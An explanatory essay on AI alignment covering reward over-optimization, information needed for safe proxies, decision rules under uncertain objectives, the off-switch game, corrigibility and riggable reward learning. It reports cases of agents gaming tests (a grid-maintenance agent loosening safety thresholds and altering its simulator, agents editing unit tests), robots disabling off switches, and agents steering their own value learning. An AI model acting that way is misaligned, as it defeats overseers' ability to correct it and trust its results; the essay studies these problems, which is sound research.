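| n | Divergence in bits | Chance of choosing a trick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
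| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.6% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 9.5% | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 63% | −5.96 |

Every row uses the same reward model, which scores 999 in 1,000 responses correctly. Using it to choose among ten candidates improves the answers considerably, but using it to choose among a thousand makes them terrible.

Researchers call this *over-optimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they selected harder for a smaller model's score, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n they fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants for each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, so with the same α and half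 the β, the divergence can be four times as large before the stand-in's score starts to fall. The experiments used language models much weaker than today's, and the stand-in was itself a model, so the constants don't carry over to people's judgements of current systems.

### How much information strong optimization demands

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure the required information in bits. In their model, a designer sends information about a true objective, and an agent that knows its environment fully maximises a proxy built from that information. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, probably with catastrophic results.

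Let V be the lowest average performance that counts as safe, and let q be a small number slightly above the average performance of an agent that maximises an unrelated objective. Let a be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming at that particular outcome could bring it about. Then a safe proxy must carry at least

(1/a) × [V log₂ (V/q) + (1 − V) log₂ ((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

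bits about the true objective. If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. That is cheap when a is one in ten, since the total is then only 40 bits. When a is one in a million, the total is 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/a as the length of a contingency plan. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify enough safe ones for at least one of them to be within reach.

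Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a proxy that rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this to reports published in 2026 of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark scores. They estimate that describing one complete future of such a system might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of futures.

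These enormous totals depend on the theorem's assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. That assumption is hard to accept for human values. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the true objective. If human values took a million bits to describe, a designer who sent all of them would have specified the objective exactly, and no environment could require a billion. The bound can reach billions only because an objective with independent rewards contains at least that many bits.

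Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that this kind of generalization would hardly help. They assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. But a group such as "the power stays on and nobody tampers with the safety systems" contains both reachable and unreachable futures, and a capable agent could nearly always reach some of them. The factor 1/a would then be close to one.

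Their last theorem concerns weaker optimization. The agent now maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a safe, uninformed policy),

so a larger λ lets it go further from that policy in pursuit of the proxy. Provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any budget of bits, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a value of λ at which the agent does better than an uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't say how to find that value or how large the benefit is, and it may be tiny.

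No fixed number of bits about human values is therefore enough, because the harm an error does depends on how hard the system optimizes. Rate-distortion theory ties the number of bits only to a tolerated error. In the best-of-n example, designers who accept a 1% chance of a trick can tolerate one trick per 1,000 responses if they choose among ten. If they choose among 1,000, tricks must be no more common than about one in 100,000, and somebody has to supply the information that rules out the rest. Otherwise the designers have to accept more harm or make the system optimize less, as some cautious decision rules do.

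## Choosing actions when several candidate objectives remain

A posterior gives each candidate objective a probability but does not determine what a system should do. Suppose a system manages a woman's photographs and is deciding whether to delete the blurred ones. There is a 0.7 probability that she wants a tidy collection (objective 1) and a 0.3 probability that she wants to keep every picture (objective 2).

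| | Objective 1 (70%) | Objective 2 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Keep | 0 | 10 | 3 |

A system that acts on the most probable objective deletes the pictures, and one that averages over both objectives keeps them. The two systems have the same information and differ only in their decision rule.

### Averaging over the candidates

Dewey's value learner uses the average. As *Value learning* quotes him, he would give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions", each with a probability that depends on what the agent has done and seen. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

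Σ P(h | action) Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where h is a possible complete history and U is a candidate objective. If the agent can learn nothing more, it simply maximises 0.7 × U₁ + 0.3 × U₂. Its behaviour is then exactly that of an agent certain of this one combined objective, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out. Uncertainty about the objective changes behaviour only when the agent could still learn something.

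The average makes sense only if a point under objective 1 matters as much as a point under objective 2. Dividing all of objective 2's scores by ten would not change any choice that objective 2 recommends, so the rescaled scores may describe what she wants just as well. But deleting would then average 6.4 and keeping 0.3, so the system would delete the pictures. Multiplying objective 2's scores by any positive number below 7/9 has the same effect. People's error rates can supply a scale, but only if the learner knows how people err.

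*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* considers agents that are unsure which ethical theory to follow. It combines the theories' reward functions in a weighted sum when they share a scale. When they don't, someone has to choose how to convert between them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats the conversion as a function that takes the available strategies and the probability of each candidate objective and returns a single utility function, up to a choice of units.

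One possible conversion sets each objective's best available action to 1 and its worst to 0. Deleting the pictures then averages 0.7 and keeping them averages 0.3, so the system deletes them. But adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse this decision. If the system could also print every picture and pile the prints in the hall, and this scored −90 under objective 1 and 0 under objective 2, objective 1 would range over 100 points instead of ten. Keeping the pictures would then convert to 0.9 under objective 1. Deleting would still average 0.7, but keeping would average 0.93, so the system would keep the pictures.

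### Minimax regret and quantilizers

A system can also choose an action without assigning probabilities to the candidate objectives. Craig Boutilier and colleagues have used *minimax regret* to make decisions when they know only part of a person's utility function. The regret of an action under a candidate objective is how far it falls short of the best action for that candidate. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Deleting the pictures has a regret of 0 under objective 1 and 30 under objective 2, while keeping them has regrets of 10 and 0. The system therefore keeps the pictures, since the largest regret is 10 for keeping them and 30 for deleting them.

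Minimax regret assumes that the true objective is among the candidates, and it limits the loss whichever one it is. However, it ignores how probable each candidate is. If objective 1 had a probability of 99.9%, the system would still keep the pictures, although deleting them would have an expected value of 9.97 and keeping them 0.01. It also requires the candidates to share a common scale. If the values under objective 2 were divided by ten, the largest regret from deleting would fall to 3, and the system would delete the pictures.

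Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how hard a system optimises. She proposed it in a paper on safer alternatives to maximisers, listed in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Designers start with a base distribution of actions they consider reasonably safe, such as what people do in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top share q, weighted as in the base distribution. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as probable as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high.

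In the best-of-n example, one in 1,000 of the language model's responses is a trick with a true value of −10. With q at 10%, a quantilizer picks a trick 1% of the time and averages 0.84. With q at 1%, it picks a trick 10% of the time and averages −0.10. The limit on harm holds even if the true objective was never among the candidates, which isn't possible with the other two rules. But the designers need a base distribution in which disasters are so rare that multiplying their probability by 1/q is acceptable, and they give up any action much better than those already in it. The risk also grows with repeated choices. After 100 choices with q at 10%, the chance of at least one trick is 63%, compared with 9.5% without selection.

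### What an answer is worth

Instead of settling for one of these rules, the system can ask the woman what she wants. The *value of information* is how much better its best available decision becomes, on average, if it learns the answer first:

value = Σ P(answer) × max E[U(action) | answer] − max E[U(action)].

Without asking, the system's best option is to keep the pictures, which scores 3 on average. If it learns her objective, it deletes them under objective 1 and keeps them under objective 2, scoring 10 either way. The answer is therefore worth 7 points and contains 0.88 bits of information, the entropy of a 70:30 choice.

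Suppose the system can also move the blurred pictures to a separate folder, which scores 9.5 under both objectives. The same answer still provides 0.88 bits of information, but it now raises the score by only half a point, because the best decision without it already scores 9.5.

A less reliable answer can be worth nothing. If she is right about what she wants only 80% of the time, her answer provides 0.24 bits. That information is worth 3.8 points without the folder, more than half the value of a perfect answer, but nothing with the folder, because moving the pictures remains the best choice whatever she says. Deleting becomes better than moving only when the probability of objective 1 is above 98.3%, and keeping only when it is below 5%. One such answer can't move the probability from 70% to either threshold.

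### When to stop asking

Questions take up her time, which we can score in the same points as the outcomes. In the table, we leave out the folder and assume that each answer has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others.

| Answers so far | Probability of objective 1 | Best action | Average score | Value of learning the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Keep | 3.0 | 7.0 |
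| One for objective 1 | 90% | Delete | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Two for objective 1 | 97% | Delete | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| One for objective 2 | 37% | Keep | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Two for objective 2 | 13% | Keep | 8.7 | 1.3 |

No series of answers can be worth more than learning the objective outright, so the system should stop asking once the value in the last column falls below the number of points deducted for one question. If each question deducts 1 point, two answers for objective 1 are enough to stop.

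That condition is sufficient, but it may be better for the system to stop earlier. If each question loses the system 2 points, the best plan is to ask once and act on the answer. The first answer is worth 3.8 points. A second would be worth only about 0.5 if the first favours objective 1, and nothing if the first favours objective 2, because it couldn't change the decision.

Looking just one question ahead can also make a system stop asking too soon. If each question deducts 1 point, that method again stops after one answer and averages 5.8 points after the deduction. Asking until one objective is two answers ahead averages about 6.1. A second answer that contradicts the first is useful partly because it shows that a third question is worth asking.

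The value of a question also depends on how often the system will use the answer. If it faces the same choice 1,000 times, the benefit is 1,000 times as large, but it only has to ask once. Jeon and Van Roy showed, however, that an agent that keeps asking at regular intervals keeps losing points. The system should therefore ask less often as the answers stop changing what it does, and more often again when it meets a new kind of decision.

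### The off switch

The same calculation can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In an *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot share an objective that the human knows and the robot has to infer. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

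Suppose the photograph system proposes to delete the pictures, and being switched off scores 0. Deleting at once averages 1 point. If the woman always decides correctly, waiting for her decision averages 7, because deletion goes ahead only when it is worth 10. The system gains 6 points on average by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never does better by disabling the switch, and that it strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good, and free information can't have a negative expected value.

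Waiting can be better even if the woman sometimes makes the wrong decision. If she is wrong a share e of the time, waiting averages 7 − 13e, which is better than deleting at once as long as e is below 46%. But the acceptable error rate falls as the system becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure of objective 1, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

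They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. If her decision did not depend on the value, s would be zero and her use of the switch would give the robot no information about it.

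A robot can be too uncertain about its objective. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain becomes too inefficient to be useful.

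The human also has to know enough about the situation. If the system has found a sharp copy of every blurred picture and the woman can't see the copies, she may stop a deletion she would have wanted had she known about them. Although she is perfectly rational, her decision is as unreliable a guide to what she wants as a mistake would be. Jeon and Van Roy criticise assistance games for assuming that both players know the environment fully.

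### When deference ends

A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, and none once it expects to learn nothing more from correction. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation of their own model, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

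*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this problem between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, CHAI. Uncertainty makes a system open to correction only on the points it is uncertain about. In the paper's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It has a reason to listen to what people say about colours, but not to their objections to the paperclips.

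Defenders of the approach reply that a system that has learned people's values correctly no longer needs correcting, and that deferring anyway would sometimes let a person's mistake override a better judgement. This is a good reply if the system's candidate objectives include the true one and its model of human error is right. But critics want an off switch for cases where value learning has gone wrong. A system with a wrong model of human error can become confident in the wrong objective. It would then treat people's objections as further mistakes and no longer accept the correction it needs.

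*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes such a case. A robot can take a safe route worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky route whatever the human recommends. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected score by 2.5 points. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the expected score is negative whatever strategy the human uses. Adding an off switch along the risky route changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects a higher score if it ignores the switch.

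Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage. In the photographs example, suppose the system gives objective 2 a probability of one in 10,000 and believes that the woman presses the wrong button 1% of the time. When she tries to stop the deletion, the probability of objective 2 rises to only about 1%, and the system still expects 9.7 points from going ahead. A second press would make the system stop if it treated her errors as independent. If the prior were zero, the probability would stay at zero however many times she pressed.

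Forcing the robot to shut down on command helps in Carey's game. The human recommends the safe route and then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot can go around the place where the switch works, the faulty version will go around it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain.

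Carey concludes that designers need shutdown to work under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct, rather than that the whole prior and reward function are. Uncertainty about the objective can still be useful in such a system because it gives the machine reasons to ask and wait in ordinary cases, but it can't be the safeguard against errors in the prior or reward function.

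### Reading actions as messages

A robot may also fail to respond because it misreads what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. After two blocks, one possible shape needs two more at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, and the robot gives it a prior probability of b.

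A robot that reads actions literally assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the second could start with either block. When the robot sees a side block, its probability for the first shape therefore rises to at most

2b / (1 + b),

however competent it thinks the person is. If b is 0.3, the limit is 0.46. The robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds the side block. Either way it completes the wrong shape, and the person can do nothing to prevent it.

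Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people choose actions partly to inform it. A person who wanted the second shape would start on top, because that leaves no doubt. If the person places a side block instead, the robot concludes in one step that they want the first shape, even if b was low. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a class of games in which people can signal their goals this clearly, one round of such reasoning is enough to reach an optimal strategy for the whole game.

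This is partly a reply to the worry that such robots depend too heavily on how people behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot responds more to people's actions whether or not its model of them is accurate, which gives people more control over the result. However, someone who wants the second shape and happens to start at the side will now get the first. The method also wouldn't help with an objective that the designers left off the robot's list.

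Larger assistance games are much harder to solve because the robot has to plan how each action will change both what it knows and what it builds. Exact solutions are intractable in general. The one-step method avoids most of that planning because a single action reveals the goal. Human values are unlikely to be so easy to signal, since a person can seldom choose one action that distinguishes the future they prefer from every alternative.

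### Learning that the learner can steer

All these calculations treat the objective as a fact that the evidence reveals, but Dewey's rule doesn't guarantee this. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign to the candidate objectives in that future. If its actions can change those probabilities, it has a reason to shift them toward whichever objective is easiest to satisfy.

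*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of the first parent they ask. The banker objective is easy to satisfy and worth 10 points, and the doctor objective is worth 1. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average of the objectives it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the objective and the agent's observations only provide evidence about it. Whether the child's learning process has these properties depends on what the child knows about the parents.

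| What the child knows | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under both objectives, the child will still ask her and score 9 rather than 1. If the child starts out undecided between the careers, the mother's answer reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. But the child already knew what she would say, so the entropy falls without the child learning anything new.

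With the coin flips, the child can't make either career more likely on average, but the choice of parent still matters when the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the opposite result. Both objectives remain equally likely, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will reverse them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

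An agent may also avoid evidence about its objective. In another experiment, a simulated agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its objective gave banker and doctor equal weight until it asked them. It pursued the money without asking, which scored 4.9 points under this mixed objective. Under the doctor objective it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

Their remedy is to define the objective by what the agent would have learned under a fixed policy that it doesn't control. For example, an agent told to satisfy whatever wish someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time has an incentive to write the wish itself. It has no such incentive if it is told to satisfy the wish the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Armstrong had earlier proposed an "indifferent" agent, which likewise has no incentive to manipulate which values it acquires.

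The remedy makes the learning process uninfluenceable, but designers have to specify a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. So a system that people can keep correcting needs a safeguard to stop it from influencing their corrections, and the most reliable safeguard Armstrong and colleagues describe leaves less room for later corrections.

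### Starting with modest knowledge

A system might not need to know much about human values at the start. In online discussions, some people who work on alignment have proposed that it learn in two stages. It would first learn enough to keep people safe, let them think and talk freely, and want to find out what else they value. It would then learn the rest from what they conclude. One participant compares the first stage to a guide for alien zookeepers who already understand the biochemistry of life on Earth. A single textbook might be enough to keep most humans alive. At about one bit per character, a textbook of 2 million characters would contain 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes, and a language model may already hold most of that information.

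But a zoo can keep its animals alive without leaving them free. Knowledge of how to keep people alive omits most of what they care about, and a powerful system can do great harm by changing things its objective leaves out. In addition to the zookeeper's guide, the first stage therefore has to include what counts as freedom, pressure and manipulation. These may be among the harder concepts to specify.

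It also assumes that people are right about how they want to work out their values, even if they are wrong about much else. One supporter concedes that this assumption isn't quite true. He wants to be free from an AI's arguments about his values only because he doesn't know how to hear them safely, and if he did, he might prefer to listen. People's conclusions may also depend on which arguments they hear first, so a system that chose the order could steer the second stage towards values that were easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the system would have to aim for something like what people would conclude without its influence.

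A system's motivation to learn the rest of human values matters as much as what it knows at the start. If it maximised its first approximation, it would score worse on that approximation whenever people revised it, so it would have a reason to stop them. It needs to treat the approximation as evidence about a target it doesn't yet know. Even then, the fully updated deference problem returns if its way of learning is wrong.

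The proposal works best when one action is good under every remaining objective, such as moving blurred pictures to a folder. The folder reduced the value of learning the objective from 7 points to 0.5, so the system could safely put off learning it for a while. But this depended on the folder scoring 9.5 under both objectives. If the woman would hate to have her pictures moved, and moving them scored −20 under objective 2, the folder's average would fall to 0.65. Keeping the pictures would again be the best choice, and learning the objective would again be worth 7 points. A system that starts with modest knowledge therefore still needs some information about what people value to know which of its actions are safe.

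## Making a system pursue the objective the evidence picks out

A rule for acting under uncertainty is useful only if the machine follows it, and developers cannot write a rule or an objective directly into a neural network. They adjust billions of weights until the network behaves well in training, but good behavior in training does not determine what it will pursue afterwards. In an online discussion of Wentworth's talk, one commenter argued that getting a system to pursue the intended objective is the hard part of alignment, and that counting bits of information about human values leaves it out.

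### Narrowing and aiming

The commenter started from a view they attributed to Yudkowsky, that the hardest part is getting a very capable system to bring about any specified result at all, because by default it will optimize for something no programmer had in mind. Wentworth thought this was basically the same problem as his own. He said it might be easy to get a system to do some things, but not most of the things people care about. The commenter replied that the difficulty applies to every final result. A system may well gather energy and materials, which help with almost any goal, but nobody knows how to choose what it will use them for.

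The commenter added that information about values is already plentiful. A camera pointed at almost anything in today's world supplies some, and so does the internet. But people lack a way to use this information to narrow the possible policies or algorithms to those with a particular final result.

Wentworth answered that a bit is the ability to halve a search space, so people who can't use their data to narrow the space don't have information about it. The commenter objected that information sets a maximum on performance but doesn't guarantee a minimum. For example, someone with a very fast channel to a person who speaks another language has a translation problem rather than a shortage of information. The commenter also thought Wentworth was using "information" to mean "what we know how to do". When nobody has a clear list of the possible solutions to a problem, pieces of progress on it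 aren't interchangeable the way bits are.

Wentworth then partly conceded the point. He said that Shannon's formula measures an amount of information without settling what the information is about. The difficulty is more in getting bits that are "about" human values than in getting enough bits.

Part of this dispute is about what "information" means. Suppose the foreign speaker says one of 1,024 equally likely sentences. A listener who knows the language gains ten bits, while one who thinks any sentence could have any of the meanings gains none, because all 1,024 meanings remain equally likely. Shannon's formula gives both results because the two listeners assign different probabilities to what each sentence means. Wentworth uses "information" for what the listener learns, and the commenter uses it for what the channel could carry. A dictionary would let the second listener gain the ten bits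 too. It also contains information, but about the language rather than about what this speaker wants to say.

### Information that a limited learner can use

Even a listener with the right probabilities may be unable to do the necessary computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone with an ordinary computer learns nothing from them.

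Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. A predictor f takes the evidence x and gives a probability to each possible value y of the unknown quantity. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average without the evidence. This *V-information* equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. It is never negative, because the definition requires that the observer can always ignore the evidence. As with information gain, a single case can still come out negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this happens when the model would have predicted that case better without the input.

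Suppose half of all raters prefer kind replies and half prefer blunt ones. Each record in a dataset shows which side of the screen the kind reply was randomly placed on and whether the rater pressed the left or right button. The rater prefers kindness exactly when the side and the button match. The learner can only take evidence from the side and the button separately and add it up.

| What the learner sees | Mutual information with the preference | Information this learner can use |
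|---|---|---|
| Side only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Button only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Side and button | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Side, button and a column showing whether they match | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra column contains nothing that wasn't already in the data, and processing data can't increase mutual information. It can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage of their measure, since much of machine learning consists of turning raw data into features that make prediction easier. Processing can also reduce usable information. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a network's internal representation can hold a lot of information about something in such a tangled form that a later model can use little of it.

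Camera footage and the internet have high mutual information with human values, as the commenter said. Until recently, no machine could use much of that information, but pretraining has changed that. When a simple classifier can predict wellbeing from a language model's representation of a text, the model has done something like adding the extra column. Much of the translation problem has therefore proved tractable, at least for values that people write about.

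V-information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of an estimate from samples. For typical sets of predictors, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. Developers could use this to estimate how much a set of ratings helps a given kind of model predict people's judgements. But the estimate would measure only prediction, and a system can predict what people want without acting on it.

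### What training passes on

Suppose designers know exactly which of 1,024 equally likely objectives people want, and they train a system to pursue it. If the system would end up with the same objective whichever one they trained it for, such as getting a high score by any means, the mutual information between the intended objective and the one the system pursues is zero. If training produces the intended objective half of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the mutual information is about four bits. More evidence about people can't raise either figure, because the designers already have all ten bits needed to identify the objective.

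The steps form a chain:

values → evidence → chosen objective → pursued objective.

As in Cao's model of feedback, a later step can't restore information that an earlier one has lost. This partly supports Wentworth, because bits can then measure aiming as well as learning. Designers who can't control the last step have not narrowed down the systems they might end up with. But the commenter's main claim still holds. If the last step loses most of the information, people can't make up for it by collecting more evidence about values. They need to know more about how training shapes a network.

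The disagreement, then, is about which step loses the most information. The last step doesn't lose all of it, since post-training does change how models behave. It is harder to tell how much gets through, because developers judge the result by behaviour. A system that pursues what is good for people may behave in every test like one that pursues their approval, much like the tank and brightness detectors in the parable.

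### Values that refer to a person's model of the world

When Wentworth spoke of bits "about" human values, he meant a difficulty he describes in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees, other people's happiness, and what became of someone who disappeared ten years ago. They infer these things from what they see and hear, which in statistical terms makes the things *latent variables* in a person's model of the world. Yet people care about the things themselves rather than their own estimates of them, so they want their friends to be happy and not just to look happy.

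If Z stands for the latent variables and u is the function that scores them, a person who chooses perfectly will take the action a with the highest value of

E[u(Z) | a, what the person has seen].

Their behaviour depends only on this estimate. It can't show how much they care about a stranger their choices will never affect, although they may care a great deal.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Suppose 2% of the pictures from that world show some sign of it, and the person looks at ten. They have an 82% chance of seeing no sign of it and ranking the world as if it were not happening. If they see a mass grave, it will probably be in a picture of a news broadcast. An AI that learned from such rankings could conclude that people want to keep genocides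 out of the news.

The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they would often be unable to predict the consequences. Some actions might not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

Some latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but an AI that uses a better model will have no variable matching "happiness of ghosts". Wentworth compares learning values without matching the person's model to the AI's to learning to imitate a text-search program without any access to text.

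This problem also affects counting bits, because mutual information is defined between two variables, and here nobody has yet specified one of them in terms the machine can use. Until someone does, a learner can't tell whether its bits are about the friend's happiness or the friend's smile.

One reader added that designers should not impose a way of matching the models from outside. A person who learns that there are no ghosts may stop caring about them, or may decide that they really cared about honouring the dead. The right response depends partly on the person's other values, so a system can't match the models first and learn the values afterwards.

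### Natural abstractions

Wentworth thinks some latent variables do correspond to things in the world. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would therefore have reason to notice the pattern. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalizes this to the claim that a wide range of learners will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts are useful for prediction. If so, people could state an objective using concepts the machine already has, much as a manager can direct a team without describing any muscle movements.

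The commenter who had distinguished narrowing from aiming added that if a result can be expressed in natural abstractions, getting a machine to bring it about no longer seems to have much to do with human values. Wentworth agreed and counted this as one of the hypothesis's advantages. It also makes the problem of giving a machine a chosen goal easier to isolate. Developers could try to build a system whose only final goal was to fill a warehouse with diamonds. If they failed because the system ended up with some other goal, more evidence about people would not have helped.

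Language models offer some evidence for the hypothesis. For example, they represent wellbeing and appear to group many kinds of bad conduct together. But these models learned from human writing, so their concepts show that a machine can learn human abstractions from people, not that it would find them on its own. A stronger test would compare people's concepts with those of a system trained on other data, such as physical measurements.

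There are also reasons for doubt. People can have clear concepts of things that don't exist, such as ghosts and perpetual motion machines. A concept can also matter a great deal to people without being much use for prediction. For example, a system that predicts what people will do gains a lot from the concept of a person, but perhaps little from drawing the line between persuasion and manipulation where people would want it.

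Human values may be a natural abstraction, but so is what raters approve of, and that concept is highly predictive for a system that raters train. People would still have to find the right concept among similar ones and connect it to what the system does.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a way to make that connection. It relies on interpretability tools, which let researchers read what is going on inside a network, and on two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis. The other is that the network contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for plans that achieve it. Researchers would then

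1. find the network's internal concept for the target they want, such as human values or the user's intention
2. find the search process
3. rewire the search process so that the concept becomes its goal.

If this worked, it would eliminate the *inner alignment* problem of making a trained system pursue the intended target. People would still have to choose the right target, which is the *outer alignment* problem. Specifying that target could take little information, since the network would already contain most of the description.

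Wentworth says researchers would probably have to write the target in the network's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". They would also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed system became capable. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

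Others have pointed out that a system early in training may not yet have the relevant concept. A system's own intentions may also be harder to find than its concepts of outside things. To find a concept of dogs, researchers can show the network dogs and see which neurons respond, but they can't show it its own intentions in the same way.

Rohin Shah doubted that powerful systems will contain a search process of the right kind. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, so its success would depend mostly on which plans it generates. Finding the best of 10¹⁰⁰ plans takes about 332 bits of optimization, while choosing the best of a million takes only about 20. If the network still finds the best plan, the process that generates the plans has supplied the other 312 bits. Changing the goal used in the final choice would not change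 that process.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate the shortcuts it needs for a new goal. Someone looking for a route through a maze can first ignore the walls, which gives the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide. This works for any start and finish. People also seem to have a search process that accepts new goals. Wentworth's example is a colleague who, within a couple of years, built a prototype of an office, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and found housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He conceded that most people act out of habit most of the time, so a person whose search process was fixed on one target would be very unlike a normal human.

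Shah asked which goal researchers would replace, since such a system keeps setting itself new subgoals. Wentworth answered that they would replace only the outermost goal, so that the system could still search for ways to achieve its subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

Another commenter thought that specialized methods would usually do better. A chess engine is fast partly because its shortcuts are designed for winning. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A third participant replied that a redirected system can be worse at its new goal than at its old one, as long as it is good enough. Whether the weaker performance is acceptable depends on how much competition the system faces from systems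 that nobody has redirected.

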